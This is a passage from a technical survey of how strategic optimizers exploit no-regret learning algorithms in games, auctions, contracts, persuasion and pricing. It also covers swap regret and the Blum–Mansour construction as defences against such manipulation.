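The experiment was unlikely to detect the effect at a step size of 1/√T. At that step size, the researchers' alternating strategy would gain about 2.6 over 5,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with full information, while the random draws alone give the total a standard deviation of about 58. The researchers suspect that noise is hiding the gain, but they leave open whether bandit feedback removes it.

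### Pure actions are enough

The optimizer can come within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total payoff without randomizing. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider an optimizer that computes the learner's current probabilities and plays the single action that does best against them. This earns at least V in every round, or at least VT over T rounds, and no plan, even one that uses mixed strategies, can earn more than VT plus the learner's regret bound.

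They also show that the optimizer can preserve both kinds of surplus while playing only pure actions. For the passive kind, it plays each action as often as its max-min strategy prescribes, rounded to whole numbers, in any order. With payoffs between −1 and 1, this guarantees at least the continuous-time surplus minus the number of actions that strategy uses. The active kind requires a small enough step size and the same condition on the learner's best responses as before. The optimizer must also keep its action counts close to the prescribed proportions throughout the game.

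Pure play can even earn more than mixed play, because mixing averages away some of the payoff differences that move the learner. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments, the opponent alternated between the mixes (5/9, 2/9, 2/9) and (1/9, 4/9, 4/9). Against Hedge with a small step size η, this earns about ηT/27 over T rounds, while cycling through rock, paper and scissors earns about ηT/3. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the totals are about 3.7 and 33.

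### Noise and shrinking step sizes

These results assume that the learner records its payoffs exactly and keeps η constant. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis drop both assumptions. Random errors affect the learner's payoff totals, and its step size in round t is proportional to t^(−ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1. The optimizer knows the payoffs and the update rule, but fixes its moves in advance and never sees the errors.

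A shrinking step size removes most of the passive surplus because the learner starts with large steps and rejects inferior actions early. In the passing example without noise, a step size of 1/√t limits the optimizer's gain from a fair coin to about 2, however long the game lasts. With a constant step size of 1/√T, the gain is 41 over 10,000 rounds and 405 over a million.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that any strategy chosen without regard to T earns only a bounded surplus, provided the learner's probability of playing inferior actions falls fast enough and large errors are rare enough. For Hedge and the Euclidean rule, errors with zero mean and finite variance meet these conditions, whether they are fresh each round or accumulate independently. Tsallis entropy with parameter q between 0 and 1 also requires ρ < q.

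Alternating is more profitable against Hedge with a step size of 1/√t, though, because the early steps are large. In matching pennies without noise, it earns about 99 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 50 against Hedge with a constant step size of 0.01.

The paper also describes a gain that depends on which mix the learner plays when several actions are tied. Suppose that in matching pennies the learner wins 3 instead of 1 when both players show heads. The optimizer's max-min strategy is then to show heads with probability 1/3. Both learner actions do equally well against this strategy, so Hedge keeps playing each with probability 1/2. The learner's safe strategy, however, is to show heads with probability 1/3. The optimizer can earn 0 per round by playing tails against the even mix, which is more than the game value of −1/3.

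The optimizer can exploit this by playing tails slightly more often than in its max-min strategy, but if it goes too far, the learner adjusts. With a constant step size of 0.01, the best fixed strategy replaces about 12 heads with tails over the whole game and earns a surplus of about 6. A learner with a shrinking step size reacts less and less, so the optimizer can keep adding tails, and its surplus grows as T^ρ. This kind of exploitation works in any game where the learner's average long-run response is exploitable and the optimizer can estimate that response well enough to find a profitable move.

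The table shows how the guaranteed surplus grows when the conditions for each method hold.

| Errors in the learner's totals | Exploiting where it settles | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| None, or fresh each round | T^ρ | T^(1−ρ) |
| Accumulating, ρ at least 1/2 | T^ρ | T^(1−ρ), if the distribution of the scaled errors changes slowly enough |
| Accumulating, ρ below 1/2 | T^ρ | Can be smaller |

At the usual choice of ρ = 1/2, both methods earn on the order of √T, as they would without noise. Noise weakens alternating play when errors accumulate and the step size shrinks more slowly (ρ < 1/2). Accumulated errors grow as √t, so their effect on the learner's choice grows as t^(1/2−ρ) and eventually outweighs the regularizer. As a result, the learner plays a nearly pure strategy that one more round hardly changes. In matching pennies, alternating play then earns only on the order of √T, and no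 sequence fixed in advance can earn a higher order.

The researchers illustrated this with 5,000 simulated runs of rock-paper-scissors, each lasting a million rounds, against Hedge with accumulating errors. The learner's final strategies clustered near the uniform mix when ρ was above 1/2, stayed spread out when it was 1/2, and moved close to pure actions when it was below 1/2. The researchers did not measure how much the optimizer earned.

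### When a surplus of order √T matters

For Hedge with three actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and the best constant step size, an opponent's surplus is at most about 0.15 per round over 100 rounds, 0.015 over 10,000 and 0.0015 over a million. A learner in a long game with substantial stakes can usually ignore this surplus. In a short game, or where profit margins are thin, as in automated market-making, the surplus may be worth an opponent's effort.

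Restarting a learner lets an opponent gain more. If the learner forgets everything every 100 rounds, the opponent can collect the early gains again after each restart, and the limit on its gains over 10,000 rounds rises from 148 to about 1,480. A constant step size that is too large for the length of the game also helps the opponent. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, an opponent that alternates between its two actions gains about 0.05 per round against Hedge for as long as the game lasts.

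A surplus of this size is also hard to detect. With η = 0.01, an opponent gains about 50 by alternating over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, but the total has a standard deviation of about 100 from chance alone. A longer game doesn't make the surplus easier to detect if the designer scales the step size as 1/√T, because the gain and the standard deviation both grow as √T. Pooling the records of many learners does, because across 100 independent games of this kind the learners' expected total loss is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,000.

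## Exploitation in auctions, contracts and pricing

Buying and selling is a general-sum game because a trade can benefit both sides. A seller who plans around a buyer's learning rule can gain an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Hartline credits Braverman and colleagues with introducing the study of manipulating learners, in a model with one seller and one buyer.

### Luring a buyer with free items

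In each of T rounds, the seller offers one item. The buyer's value for the item is random each round, and only the buyer knows it. Half of the time the value is 1/4, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. A posted price of 1/4 sells in every round, a price of 1/2 in half of them and a price of 1 in a quarter, so each earns 1/4 per round on average. A 1981 result by Roger Myerson implies that no one-round selling method earns more from a rational buyer. The most a seller could hope to collect per round is the buyer's average value, 1/2.

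The buyer is a mean-based learner that keeps a separate record for each of its three values. Against a fixed price, it learns to buy when its value is above the price, and the seller earns about T/4.

Suppose the seller instead lets the buyer bid either 0, which wins nothing, or 1, which always wins. The winner pays nothing in the first half of the game and 1 in the second half. The table shows what the buyer gains in each round by bidding 1. (It treats each value as if it came up in every round, which doesn't affect when the buyer switches.)

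| Buyer's value | Gain per round, first half | Gain per round, second half | When it stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | After round 2T/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | At the end |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

From round T/2 to round 2T/3, the seller collects 1 in every round, or T/6 in total. In the last third, it collects 1 in half of the rounds, for another T/6. Its revenue is T/3, compared with T/4 from any posted price. The seller fails to collect T/6 of the value. The buyer keeps T/8 of this from the rounds when its value is 1, and the other T/24 is lost because the buyer stops buying at a value of 1/4.

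The seller can capture almost all of this by offering more options that open at different times. Each option is free at first and then costs 1 per round until the end of the game. In a game of 15,000 rounds, suppose the first option is free for 1,500 rounds. At a value of 1/4, the buyer gains 375 from it and then loses 3/4 per round, which wipes out the gain after another 500 rounds. The seller then opens a second option, which is free for a tenth of the remaining 13,000 rounds, and the buyer moves to it. The seller repeats this pattern over the rest of the game. At a value of 1/4, the buyer pays the price of 1 in a quarter of the rounds, so its average payment equals its value.

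At a value of 1/2, the buyer stays with each option longer, pays in about half of the rounds and also ends with no profit. At a value of 1, it never leaves the first option and pays in 13,500 of the 15,000 rounds. With enough options, the seller earns about 0.475 per round out of a possible 0.5, and shorter free periods bring that figure closer to 0.5. Braverman and colleagues prove that, against any mean-based buyer, a seller's long-run revenue can get as close as the seller likes to the buyer's full value. The seller can set the schedule before play begins, and one version works for every distribution of values.

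### Buyers who never overbid

These schemes work only if the buyer will bid 1 for an item it values at less than 1. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, bidding above one's value is never an advantage, so a sensible buyer can rule out such bids. The seller can then still earn more than with a posted price, but the gain is smaller.

In Braverman and colleagues' example, a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2. A bid of 1/4 loses for the first third of the game, then wins and costs 1/4.

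| Buyer's value | What it bids | Average payment per round | Contribution to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 throughout | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 for a third of the game, then 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1/2 throughout | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The seller earns 7/24 per round, or about 0.292. When the buyer's value is 1, it keeps bidding 1/2 because that bid has the higher cumulative payoff until the lower bid catches up in the last round. It pays 1/2 on average for the item, compared with 1/3 on average when its value is 1/2. A rational buyer with a value of 1 would bid as it does when its value is 1/2. But external regret compares the buyer's bidding only with fixed bids, and no fixed bid would have earned it more.

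Braverman and colleagues turn this gap into a formula for the seller's best revenue. Let q_i be the probability of value v_i, x_i the share of rounds in which the buyer gets the item at that value, and u_i its average profit. The seller maximizes

Σ_i q_i (v_i x_i − u_i), subject to u_i ≥ (v_i − v_j) x_j for every lower value v_j,

with each x_i between 0 and 1 and no u_i negative. For a rational buyer, the right-hand side of the constraint would also include u_j, the profit the buyer makes at the lower value. In the example, that would require a profit of 2/3 at value 1, and the learner gets only 1/2. Solving the program for these three values gives exactly 7/24, so no other schedule does better in the long run against a no-regret buyer that never overbids.

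In general, the seller does best with a first-price auction whose reserve price, or minimum bid, falls over time. The revenue can exceed that from posted prices by any factor and still be far below the buyer's full value. Suppose values range from 1 to H and the seller earns 1 at every posted price. With a falling reserve, the seller earns on the order of ln ln H, while the buyer's full value is about ln H. If H is a million, these amounts are about 2.6 and 13.8, ignoring constants.

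A buyer can be better off when the seller exploits its learning. Braverman and colleagues left this possibility open, and a small change to their example confirms it. If the buyer's value is 1/4 with probability 0.49 and 1/2 with probability 0.26, the best posted price is 1/2, which earns the seller 0.255 per round and leaves the buyer 0.125. With the falling reserve, the seller earns 0.293 and the buyer 0.168, because the buyer gets more items.

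### Bidding algorithms that remove the advantage

Braverman and colleagues also designed a bidding algorithm that limits the seller's revenue to what the best posted price would earn. For each value, the algorithm chooses among the available bids and extra options to bid as it would at a lower value. In the first scheme above, the buyer at value 1/2 ends with a profit of 0. If it had copied its behaviour at value 1/4 and stopped after round 2T/3, its profit would have been T/6. Because the new algorithm includes this option, it stops too, which lowers the seller's revenue from T/3 to T/4.

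The proof works because a buyer with no regret about not acting as if its value were lower behaves, on average, like a buyer in a truthful auction, where nobody gains by misstating their value. Myerson's result limits the seller's revenue in any such auction. The seller may still earn more than this limit, by an amount that grows as T^(3/4) if the underlying learning rule has regret of order √T. The buyer's algorithm controls a form of swap regret in which the buyer swaps values instead of actions.

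In a simpler defence, the buyer learns a single bidding plan in which a higher value never gets a lower bid. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) describes this approach, building on work by Kumar and colleagues (2024) on first-price auctions. The plan divides the range of values into shares, so that the buyer might, for example, bid 0 for the lowest half of values and 1 for the rest. The algorithm adjusts these shares directly, according to how a small change in each would have affected the buyer's profit.

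In the first scheme above, the buyer only has to learn what share of values should bid 1. The record of that bid rises or falls by the profit at the marginal value, which is the lowest value that currently bids 1. While the item is free, every value bids 1, so the marginal value is 1/4 and the record grows to T/8. The price of 1 then brings the record back to zero by round 2T/3, and the buyer stops buying at 1/4. The marginal value becomes 1/2, where the buyer loses money and has no earlier gains to offset the loss, so the buyer soon stops buying there too. Only the value of 1 continues to buy, and the seller's revenue is again about T/4.

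Kumar and colleagues proved that one version of online gradient descent, run on these shares, is safe in first-price auctions with changing reserve prices. Zhao proved the same for any no-regret rule, including Hedge, even when the seller changes the auction format every round. In every format, a higher bid must never lower the chance of winning, and a bid of zero must cost nothing. In the proof, each round's revenue equals the revenue of some truthful auction plus a remainder, and the remainders add up to no more than the bidders' regret.

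With n bidders and K possible bids, Hedge limits the seller's extra revenue to the order of n·sqrt(T log K). For five bidders, 100 bids and a million rounds, that is about 0.011 per round, ignoring constants. Hedge is therefore exploitable when it keeps a separate record for each value, but safe from the seller when it learns the shares. In Zhao's model, bidders know the distribution of their own values and see the auction rules and all the bids after each round. The bound covers only the seller's revenue. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024) showed that manipulation is also possible in first-price auctions between two bidders.

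### Several learning buyers

Selling to several buyers makes full extraction harder. To collect all the available value, the seller must give the item to whichever buyer values it most in nearly every round, so it can't give free items to just any buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless presents an auction that collects the full expected value from any number of mean-based buyers whose values come independently from the same distribution. The seller needs to know only that the buyers are mean-based. The paper also identifies several obstacles to extending the single-buyer formula to multiple buyers who never overbid, so the best revenue in that case is less clear.

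The defences also work with several buyers. If every bidder uses a modified version of Braverman and colleagues' algorithm, or learns shares as Zhao proposes, the seller earns no more per round in the long run than it would from Myerson's optimal auction. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) note that earlier results protecting several learners at once all concerned repeated auctions. They show that other games need more than a separate defence for each learner.

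### Contracts that stop paying

An employer can use a similar lure on a worker who learns. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe work by Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) on a "free-fall" contract, which pays the worker a share of the proceeds at first and then nothing. Once the pay stops, the worker lowers their effort step by step, and the employer gets the work done in the meantime for free.

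Suppose a success is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker has three choices.

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Basic | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.34 | 0.9 |

If the employer offers the same share in every round, it must pay 20% to get basic effort or 60% to get high effort. It keeps 0.4 per round at 20% and 0.36 at 60%, so it prefers the 20% contract, under which the worker only breaks even.

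Over 1,500 rounds, the employer could pay slightly over 60% for the first 500 and nothing afterward. While paid, the worker chooses high effort and gains about 0.2 per round, though basic effort would have earned it almost as much. When the pay stops, high effort loses more per round than basic effort, so the worker switches to basic. Its cumulative payoff for basic effort is then about 100 and falls by 0.1 per round, so a mean-based worker continues unpaid for the other 1,000 rounds. The employer earns about 680, compared with 600 from the fixed contract.

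Both sides can gain if the employer waits longer before it stops paying. If it pays for 750 rounds, it earns about 645 and the worker about 75, compared with 600 and 0. But the worker would have kept 150 if it had quit as soon as the pay stopped.

The employer's gain depends on knowing when the relationship will end. Under the 500-round plan, it earns less than under the fixed contract if play ends before round 700. If play continues beyond round 1,500, the employer can return to paying 20% and keep its extra 80, but over 15,000 rounds that is only about 0.005 per round. Guruganesh and colleagues show more generally that uncertainty about the end date can reduce the employer's advantage. Their analysis covers workers with full information and workers with bandit feedback.

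### Persuading a learning receiver

In persuasion problems, one side has information and chooses what to tell the other, who then acts. Zhao lists a 2024 paper by Lin and Chen among the studies that found similar manipulation in related settings.

A website recommends products to a customer, and half the products are good. The customer can skip a product, place a small order or place a large one. A small order gains the customer 1 if the product is good and loses 1 if it is bad, while a large order gains 2 or loses 5. The website earns 1 from a small order and 1.6 from a large one. If the website follows the same policy throughout and the customer responds optimally, it can earn at most 1 per round.

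Over 1,600 rounds, the website can earn more by changing what its recommendation means halfway through. In the first half, it recommends the 400 good products and warns against the bad ones, so the customer learns to place large orders on a recommendation. In the second half, it gives the good products a new "top pick" label and recommends only the bad ones. The customer's record still favours large orders for the next 100 recommendations, then small orders for the remaining 300. If we ignore the time the customer takes to learn each label, the website earns 1,740 instead of 1,600. The customer loses 800 on the bad products in the second half, the same amount it gained from recommendations in the first.

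The website can make a lasting gain only if the customer has at least three choices. With two, low external regret for each message is enough to prevent such a gain, for the same reason as in general-sum games where the learner has two actions.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

A user who delegates decisions to a learning agent may do better by misreporting their preferences to it. In Conitzer's game, a user who reports honestly gets only about 0.5 per round against an optimizer. If the user tells the agent that Right is always worthless, the agent settles on Left, and the user gets 1 once the optimizer responds with Up. The false report works as a commitment because it changes which actions the optimizer can induce the agent to take. It helps only if the optimizer responds to it. If the optimizer kept playing Up with probability 0.49, the user would earn slightly less than with an honest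 report.

Kolumbus and Nisan studied this problem in 2022 by treating the reports that users give their agents as moves in a game between the users. They found that users can gain by misreporting their values in repeated second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves in such an auction do best by bidding their true value, but an agent that keeps losing earns 0 from every losing bid, so it has no reason to raise its bids to the value it was given. The winner may then pay less than the losing user's value, so that user may gain by exaggerating enough to win. In first-price auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that honest reports were best.

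### High prices without threats

A seller facing a no-regret rival can raise prices without threatening to punish price cuts. Economists usually attribute high prices among competing sellers to such threats, which deter each seller from cutting its price.

Suppose two sellers with no costs offer the same product to buyers who will pay up to 1 and choose the cheaper seller. If each responds to the other's price, they undercut each other until the price is close to 0. Now suppose one seller, the learner, uses a no-regret rule, while the second seller draws its price from the same distribution in every round. The second seller charges exactly 1 with probability 0.37, and at least p with probability 0.37/p for each p from 0.37 to 1. If the learner charges slightly less than p, it sells with probability 0.37/p and earns about 0.37, whichever p it chooses. The second seller can make a price just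 under 1 the learner's best choice by charging 1 slightly more often and prices just below 1 slightly less often.

The learner then charges almost 1 and sells in about 37% of rounds. The fixed seller sells in the other rounds, at an average price of about 0.58. Each earns about 0.37 per round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average. The fixed seller's prices never depend on what its rival does, so they can't serve as a threat, and the learner is doing nearly as well as it can against them. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved in 2024 that prices close to a monopolist's arise quite generally when one seller uses a no-regret rule and another optimizes against it.

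A regulator that searched pricing software for threats or agreements would therefore miss this case. Hartline points out that the regulator also couldn't distinguish a seller that deliberately leads prices upwards from one that sets a high price out of ignorance. He proposes judging each seller separately by whether its prices have low swap regret, which would mean that it responds competitively to the market. In the example, the learner would pass this test, but the fixed seller would fail because it could earn almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less than the learner. Low external regret would be too weak a requirement, since a leading seller could manipulate rivals that met it and leave consumers worse off.

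Hartline and colleagues developed a statistical test for swap regret that uses sales data instead of source code. The number of rounds required grows with the square of k·p/(α·r), where k is the number of price levels, p the highest price, α the smallest probability with which the seller tries each price, and r the regret the regulator will tolerate. With ten prices up to 1, each tried at least 5% of the time, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 21 million rounds, ignoring constants. A seller that should fail the test can pass if the regulator doesn't know its costs, because a high price may look competitive for a seller with high costs.

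### Simulations and market data

The results on buyers, contracts and threat-free pricing are theorems about idealized players. Most of the evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices by themselves comes from simulations, many using Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. It assumes the environment responds in a stable way, but this assumption fails when the rival is also learning.

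Hartline reviews two kinds of simulation in which sellers' learning algorithms arrive at high prices. In the first kind, sellers remember past prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that Q-learning sellers with a memory of the previous round learned to keep prices high through a tit-for-tat pattern that nobody had programmed. Fish and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in sellers based on large language models. In the second kind, sellers with no memory of past prices also reached high prices, apparently through statistical error. Asker and colleagues (2024) found competitive prices when the algorithm learned what every price would have earned, and higher prices when it learned only from the price it charged. The simulated markets are highly simplified, and high prices appear only in some configurations.

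Data from real markets mainly show that learners like these may be common. In the Bing study mentioned earlier, Nekipelov and colleagues (2015) couldn't observe what a click was worth to each bidder, so they looked for a value that would make the bidder's regret small, and found one for most bidders. This result fits both exploitable and robust learning rules, because both have low regret.

There is much less evidence about sellers. Search engines rarely publish how they set reserve prices. Braverman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that reserve prices change over time even when an auction has only one bidder. A seller exploiting a mean-based bidder would change its reserve prices, but so might one responding to demand.

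## Swap regret as a defence

The learner in the three-action game had no external regret, yet it would have gained by playing Mid in the rounds where it played Right. Swap regret counts this loss. For each action, it measures how much the learner would have gained by playing something else in the rounds where it played that action.

### Computing swap regret

Let p_t(a) be the probability that the learner plays action a in round t, and let u_t(a) be that action's payoff. A swap function f gives each action a replacement f(a), which may be the action itself. Swap regret after T rounds is

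max_f Σ_t Σ_a p_t(a)·[u_t(f(a)) − u_t(a)].

External regret allows only the swap functions that replace every action with a single fixed action. With three actions, there are 27 swap functions, and only three of them do this. The best swap function is still easy to find, because we can choose the replacement for each action separately.

In the example below, the learner plays A twice and then B twice.

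| Rounds | Learner plays | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total over four rounds | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |

The learner and the best fixed action, C, both earn 3, so the external regret is 0. A was the best choice in the first two rounds. In the last two, C would have earned 0.5 more per round than B, so the swap regret is 1.

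Hartline passes on an intuition from Camara and colleagues (2020). A learner that plays different actions in different rounds must have some information that distinguishes those rounds. If its swap regret is low, it has made full use of the information its own choices reveal.

### Why low swap regret limits the optimizer

The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action, weighting each round in b's group by the probability that the learner plays b. Let n_b be the group's total weight, which is the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays b. Let x_b be the optimizer's weighted average mixed strategy in the group, and let ρ_b be the most the learner could have gained per round there by playing another action. Swap regret is the sum of n_b·ρ_b over all actions. If it is small compared with T, every action b that the learner plays often is close to a best response to x_b.

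If ρ_b is 0, b is an exact best response to x_b. The optimizer could have committed to x_b and received b in reply, so by definition it earns at most the Stackelberg value V per round in this group.

If ρ_b is slightly above 0, the optimizer may earn slightly more. Hartline considers the most it could earn with any mixed strategy against which b falls short of the best response by at most ρ. This is a linear program in which ρ appears only as the limit in the constraints, so its value is made up of finitely many straight-line pieces as ρ changes. For each game there is therefore a constant C such that the value never exceeds V + Cρ, whichever action b is. (If b is never a best response, the program has no solution until ρ reaches some positive level, and a large enough C covers that case too.)

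Adding up the groups, the optimizer's expected total is at most

Σ_b n_b·(V + C·ρ_b) = VT + C × (swap regret).

If the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T, the optimizer's gain over V per round tends to zero, whatever strategy it uses. The optimizer can still earn V per round.

Deng and colleagues first proved this result in 2019. They divided the swap regret by the smallest shortfall among actions that were not exact best responses. That shortfall depends on how the game went and may shrink as T grows, so Hartline's version is better for calculating rates.

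Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves that if a learning rule has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, an optimizer can earn R/2 more than VT against it in some game. The proof constructs a game that gives the optimizer half of what the learner would gain by swapping.

In the example above, suppose move X produces the payoffs in the first two rounds and move Y produces the payoffs in the last two. When the learner plays B, the optimizer gets half of the learner's payoff from C minus its payoff from B, which is −0.2 with X and 0.25 with Y. When the learner plays A or C, the optimizer gets 0. A best-responding learner plays B only if the optimizer plays X at least 5/9 of the time, and then the optimizer averages at most 0, so V is 0. Against the learner in the table, the sequence X, X, Y, Y earns the optimizer a total of 0.5, which is half the learner's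 swap regret.

A learner therefore cannot be manipulated exactly when it has low swap regret, at least in games without private information where each player makes one choice per round. A learner without low swap regret can be exploited in some game, though not necessarily the one it is playing. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, add that low swap regret leaves an optimizer the fewest options. Any long-run pattern of play that an optimizer can bring about against a low-swap-regret learner is also possible against every other no-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions.

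### The Blum–Mansour construction

Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret rule into one with low swap regret. The learner runs one copy of the rule for each of its k actions. The copy for action a has to find the best replacement for a. In each round:

1. Every copy recommends a probability for each action. Write q_a(b) for the probability that copy a gives to action b.
2. The learner finds probabilities p such that p(b) = Σ_a p(a)·q_a(b) for every action b.
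3. It draws its action from p.
4. When it sees the payoffs u, it multiplies them by p(a) and gives the result to copy a as that copy's payoffs for the round.

The second step treats the recommendations as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. Every finite chain has a stationary distribution, which one more move does not change, and p is this distribution.

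| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy for A recommends | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Copy for B recommends | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Copy for C recommends | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Learner plays | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For instance, the learner plays A with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the payoffs are then 0, 0.5 and 1, the copy for A records 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the copy for C records 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

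Because p is stationary, drawing an action from p is equivalent to picking copy a with probability p(a) and following its recommendation. The learner's total payoff is therefore the sum of what the copies earn on their shares of the rounds. By its no-regret guarantee, copy a earns nearly as much on its share as any fixed action f(a) would have. The learner therefore earns nearly as much as it would have by replacing every a with f(a), and its swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

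In the three-action game, the copy for Right has almost no data from the first half because the learner rarely played Right then. Once the learner switches to Right, this copy soon learns that Mid has a higher payoff, and the optimizer's plan fails.

### Rate and cost

If every copy is Hedge, Hartline's bound on swap regret is k times the bound for a single Hedge learner, or 2k·sqrt(ln k / T) per round. This overstates the regret, because the copies divide the rounds between them. If copy a receives a total weight T_a, its regret is of order sqrt(T_a ln k), and the sum over copies is largest when each weight is T/k. With a base rule that doesn't need to know its weight in advance, the bound becomes

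2·sqrt(k ln k / T).

For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.036 per round, compared with 0.021 for Hedge's external regret. With k actions, the learner needs k times as many rounds to match Hedge's external-regret bound. With a thousand actions, the swap-regret bound after 10,000 rounds is 1.66 per round, which is larger than the whole payoff range. It takes ten million rounds to fall to 0.053, the bound Hedge guarantees for external regret after 10,000.

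The learner also has to store k² weights and solve a system of k equations in every round. With bandit feedback, it can combine the construction with EXP3's reward estimates.

For very large action sets, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to two algorithms, one by Dagan and colleagues (2023) and one by Peng and Rubinstein (2024). These can minimize swap regret wherever a learner can minimize external regret, even if there are too many actions to list. But the number of rounds they need is exponential in 1/r, where r is the average swap regret the designer will accept. Halving r roughly squares the number of rounds they need, but only quadruples the number needed by Blum and Mansour's construction.

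### How slow the protection can be

The proof bounds the optimizer's gain by C times the swap regret, and C can be very large. In an example from Hartline, each player has two actions. The optimizer gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets a small amount ε if the optimizer plays Up and the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise.

The Stackelberg value is 0 because the learner's best response is Right if the optimizer plays Up at all, and the optimizer earns nothing if it never plays Up. But each time the optimizer plays Up and the learner plays Left, the optimizer earns 1 and the learner's swap regret rises by ε. If the learner's average swap regret is r, with r no larger than ε, the optimizer has earned r/ε per round. For an average regret of 0.005, that is 0.05 per round when ε is 0.1, and 0.5 when ε is 0.01.

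With two actions, Hedge has low swap regret as well as low external regret, so we can use it to see how long the protection takes to work. The table assumes that the optimizer always plays Up and that Hedge uses the learning rate from Hartline's formula.

| Rounds | ε | Optimizer's average payoff | Learner's average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.0084 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |
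| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.00083 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.00083 |

With ε at 0.01, the optimizer earns about 3,990 over 10,000 rounds and the learner loses about 40. As with passive extraction in zero-sum games, the optimizer doesn't have to vary its play.

A designer who cares only about the learner's payoff can ignore this case, but the regret bound alone isn't enough to deny the optimizer its gain. Swap regret is measured in the learner's payoff units, which have no fixed relation to the optimizer's payoff. If we multiplied all the learner's payoffs by 100, its best responses and the Stackelberg value would stay the same, but C would be 100 times smaller.

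### Private information and several stages

In many games the learner knows something the optimizer doesn't, such as a buyer's value for an item. In a Bayesian game, this private information is called the learner's type, and it is drawn at random at the start of each round. A natural defence is to run a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves that an optimizer can still manipulate such a learner in some games.

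Suppose the optimizer plays X or Y in each round, and the learner is equally likely to be either of two types. The first type can play safe and receive 0.1, or bet on the optimizer's move and win or lose 1. The second type must bet, and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The optimizer earns 1 when the first type plays safe or the second type bets correctly, so it does best when only the second type knows its move.

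With a fixed strategy, the optimizer does best by playing X 55% of the time. The first type is then willing to play safe, the second type bets on X and is right 55% of the time, and the optimizer averages 0.775.

The optimizer can do better by alternating between long blocks of X and long blocks of Y. Suppose the second type's algorithm reacts quickly to recent rounds, as online gradient descent does, while the first type's algorithm changes slowly. The second type soon bets correctly in each block, but the first type sees about as many X's as Y's and keeps playing safe. The optimizer's average payoff approaches 1. Both algorithms have low swap regret, since always betting on X or always betting on Y would have earned the first type 0 on average. But the learner as a whole could tell the blocks apart, because the second type did, and the first type would have earned 1 per round by copying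 the second type's bets.

The same paper shows that if the learner runs one algorithm per type, the optimizer can earn no more in the long run than it could by playing a fixed strategy while knowing the learner's type. In this example that limit is 1, so the defence doesn't help.

The learner could instead treat each complete plan, which assigns an action to every type, as a single action. In the example, its swap regret would then include how much more "bet on X, bet on X" would have earned in the rounds where it followed "play safe, bet on X". Keeping ordinary swap regret over plans low does prevent manipulation, but N actions and C types give N^C plans, which is about a million for two actions and 20 types. The Blum–Mansour construction would then need about a trillion weights and, ignoring constants, about 1.5 billion rounds to bring its regret bound below 0.1 per round.

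Games with several stages, such as poker or bargaining, have the same difficulty, because a plan must cover every situation the learner might reach. The algorithms for very large action sets avoid listing the plans, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially in 1/r. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2024 that no algorithm can avoid such growth in general for these games.

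### Swapping behaviour instead of plans

Researchers have looked for weaker measures of regret that still prevent manipulation. They describe the learner's behaviour by the probability that it plays each action for each type. This requires 40 numbers in the last example instead of a million. The set of all such behaviours is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and its corners are the plans.

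This shorter description leaves out information. Suppose there are two types, and each plays two actions with equal probability. The learner might be mixing two plans in which the types act alike, or two in which they act differently. A swap function that replaces plans can give different results in the two cases, so the behaviour alone doesn't determine the swap regret. The following measures resolve this ambiguity in different ways.

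- **Linear swap regret** compares the learner's behaviour x with φ(x), where φ is any one affine map that turns every possible behaviour into another possible behaviour. An affine map multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant vector.
- **Polytope swap regret** splits each round's behaviour into a mix of plans and then replaces plans. It uses whichever split gives the learner the least regret.
- **Normal-form swap regret** is ordinary swap regret over plans. The learner has to say in each round which mix of plans it is using.
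- **Profile swap regret**, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues introduced, splits the average record of the whole game instead of each round.

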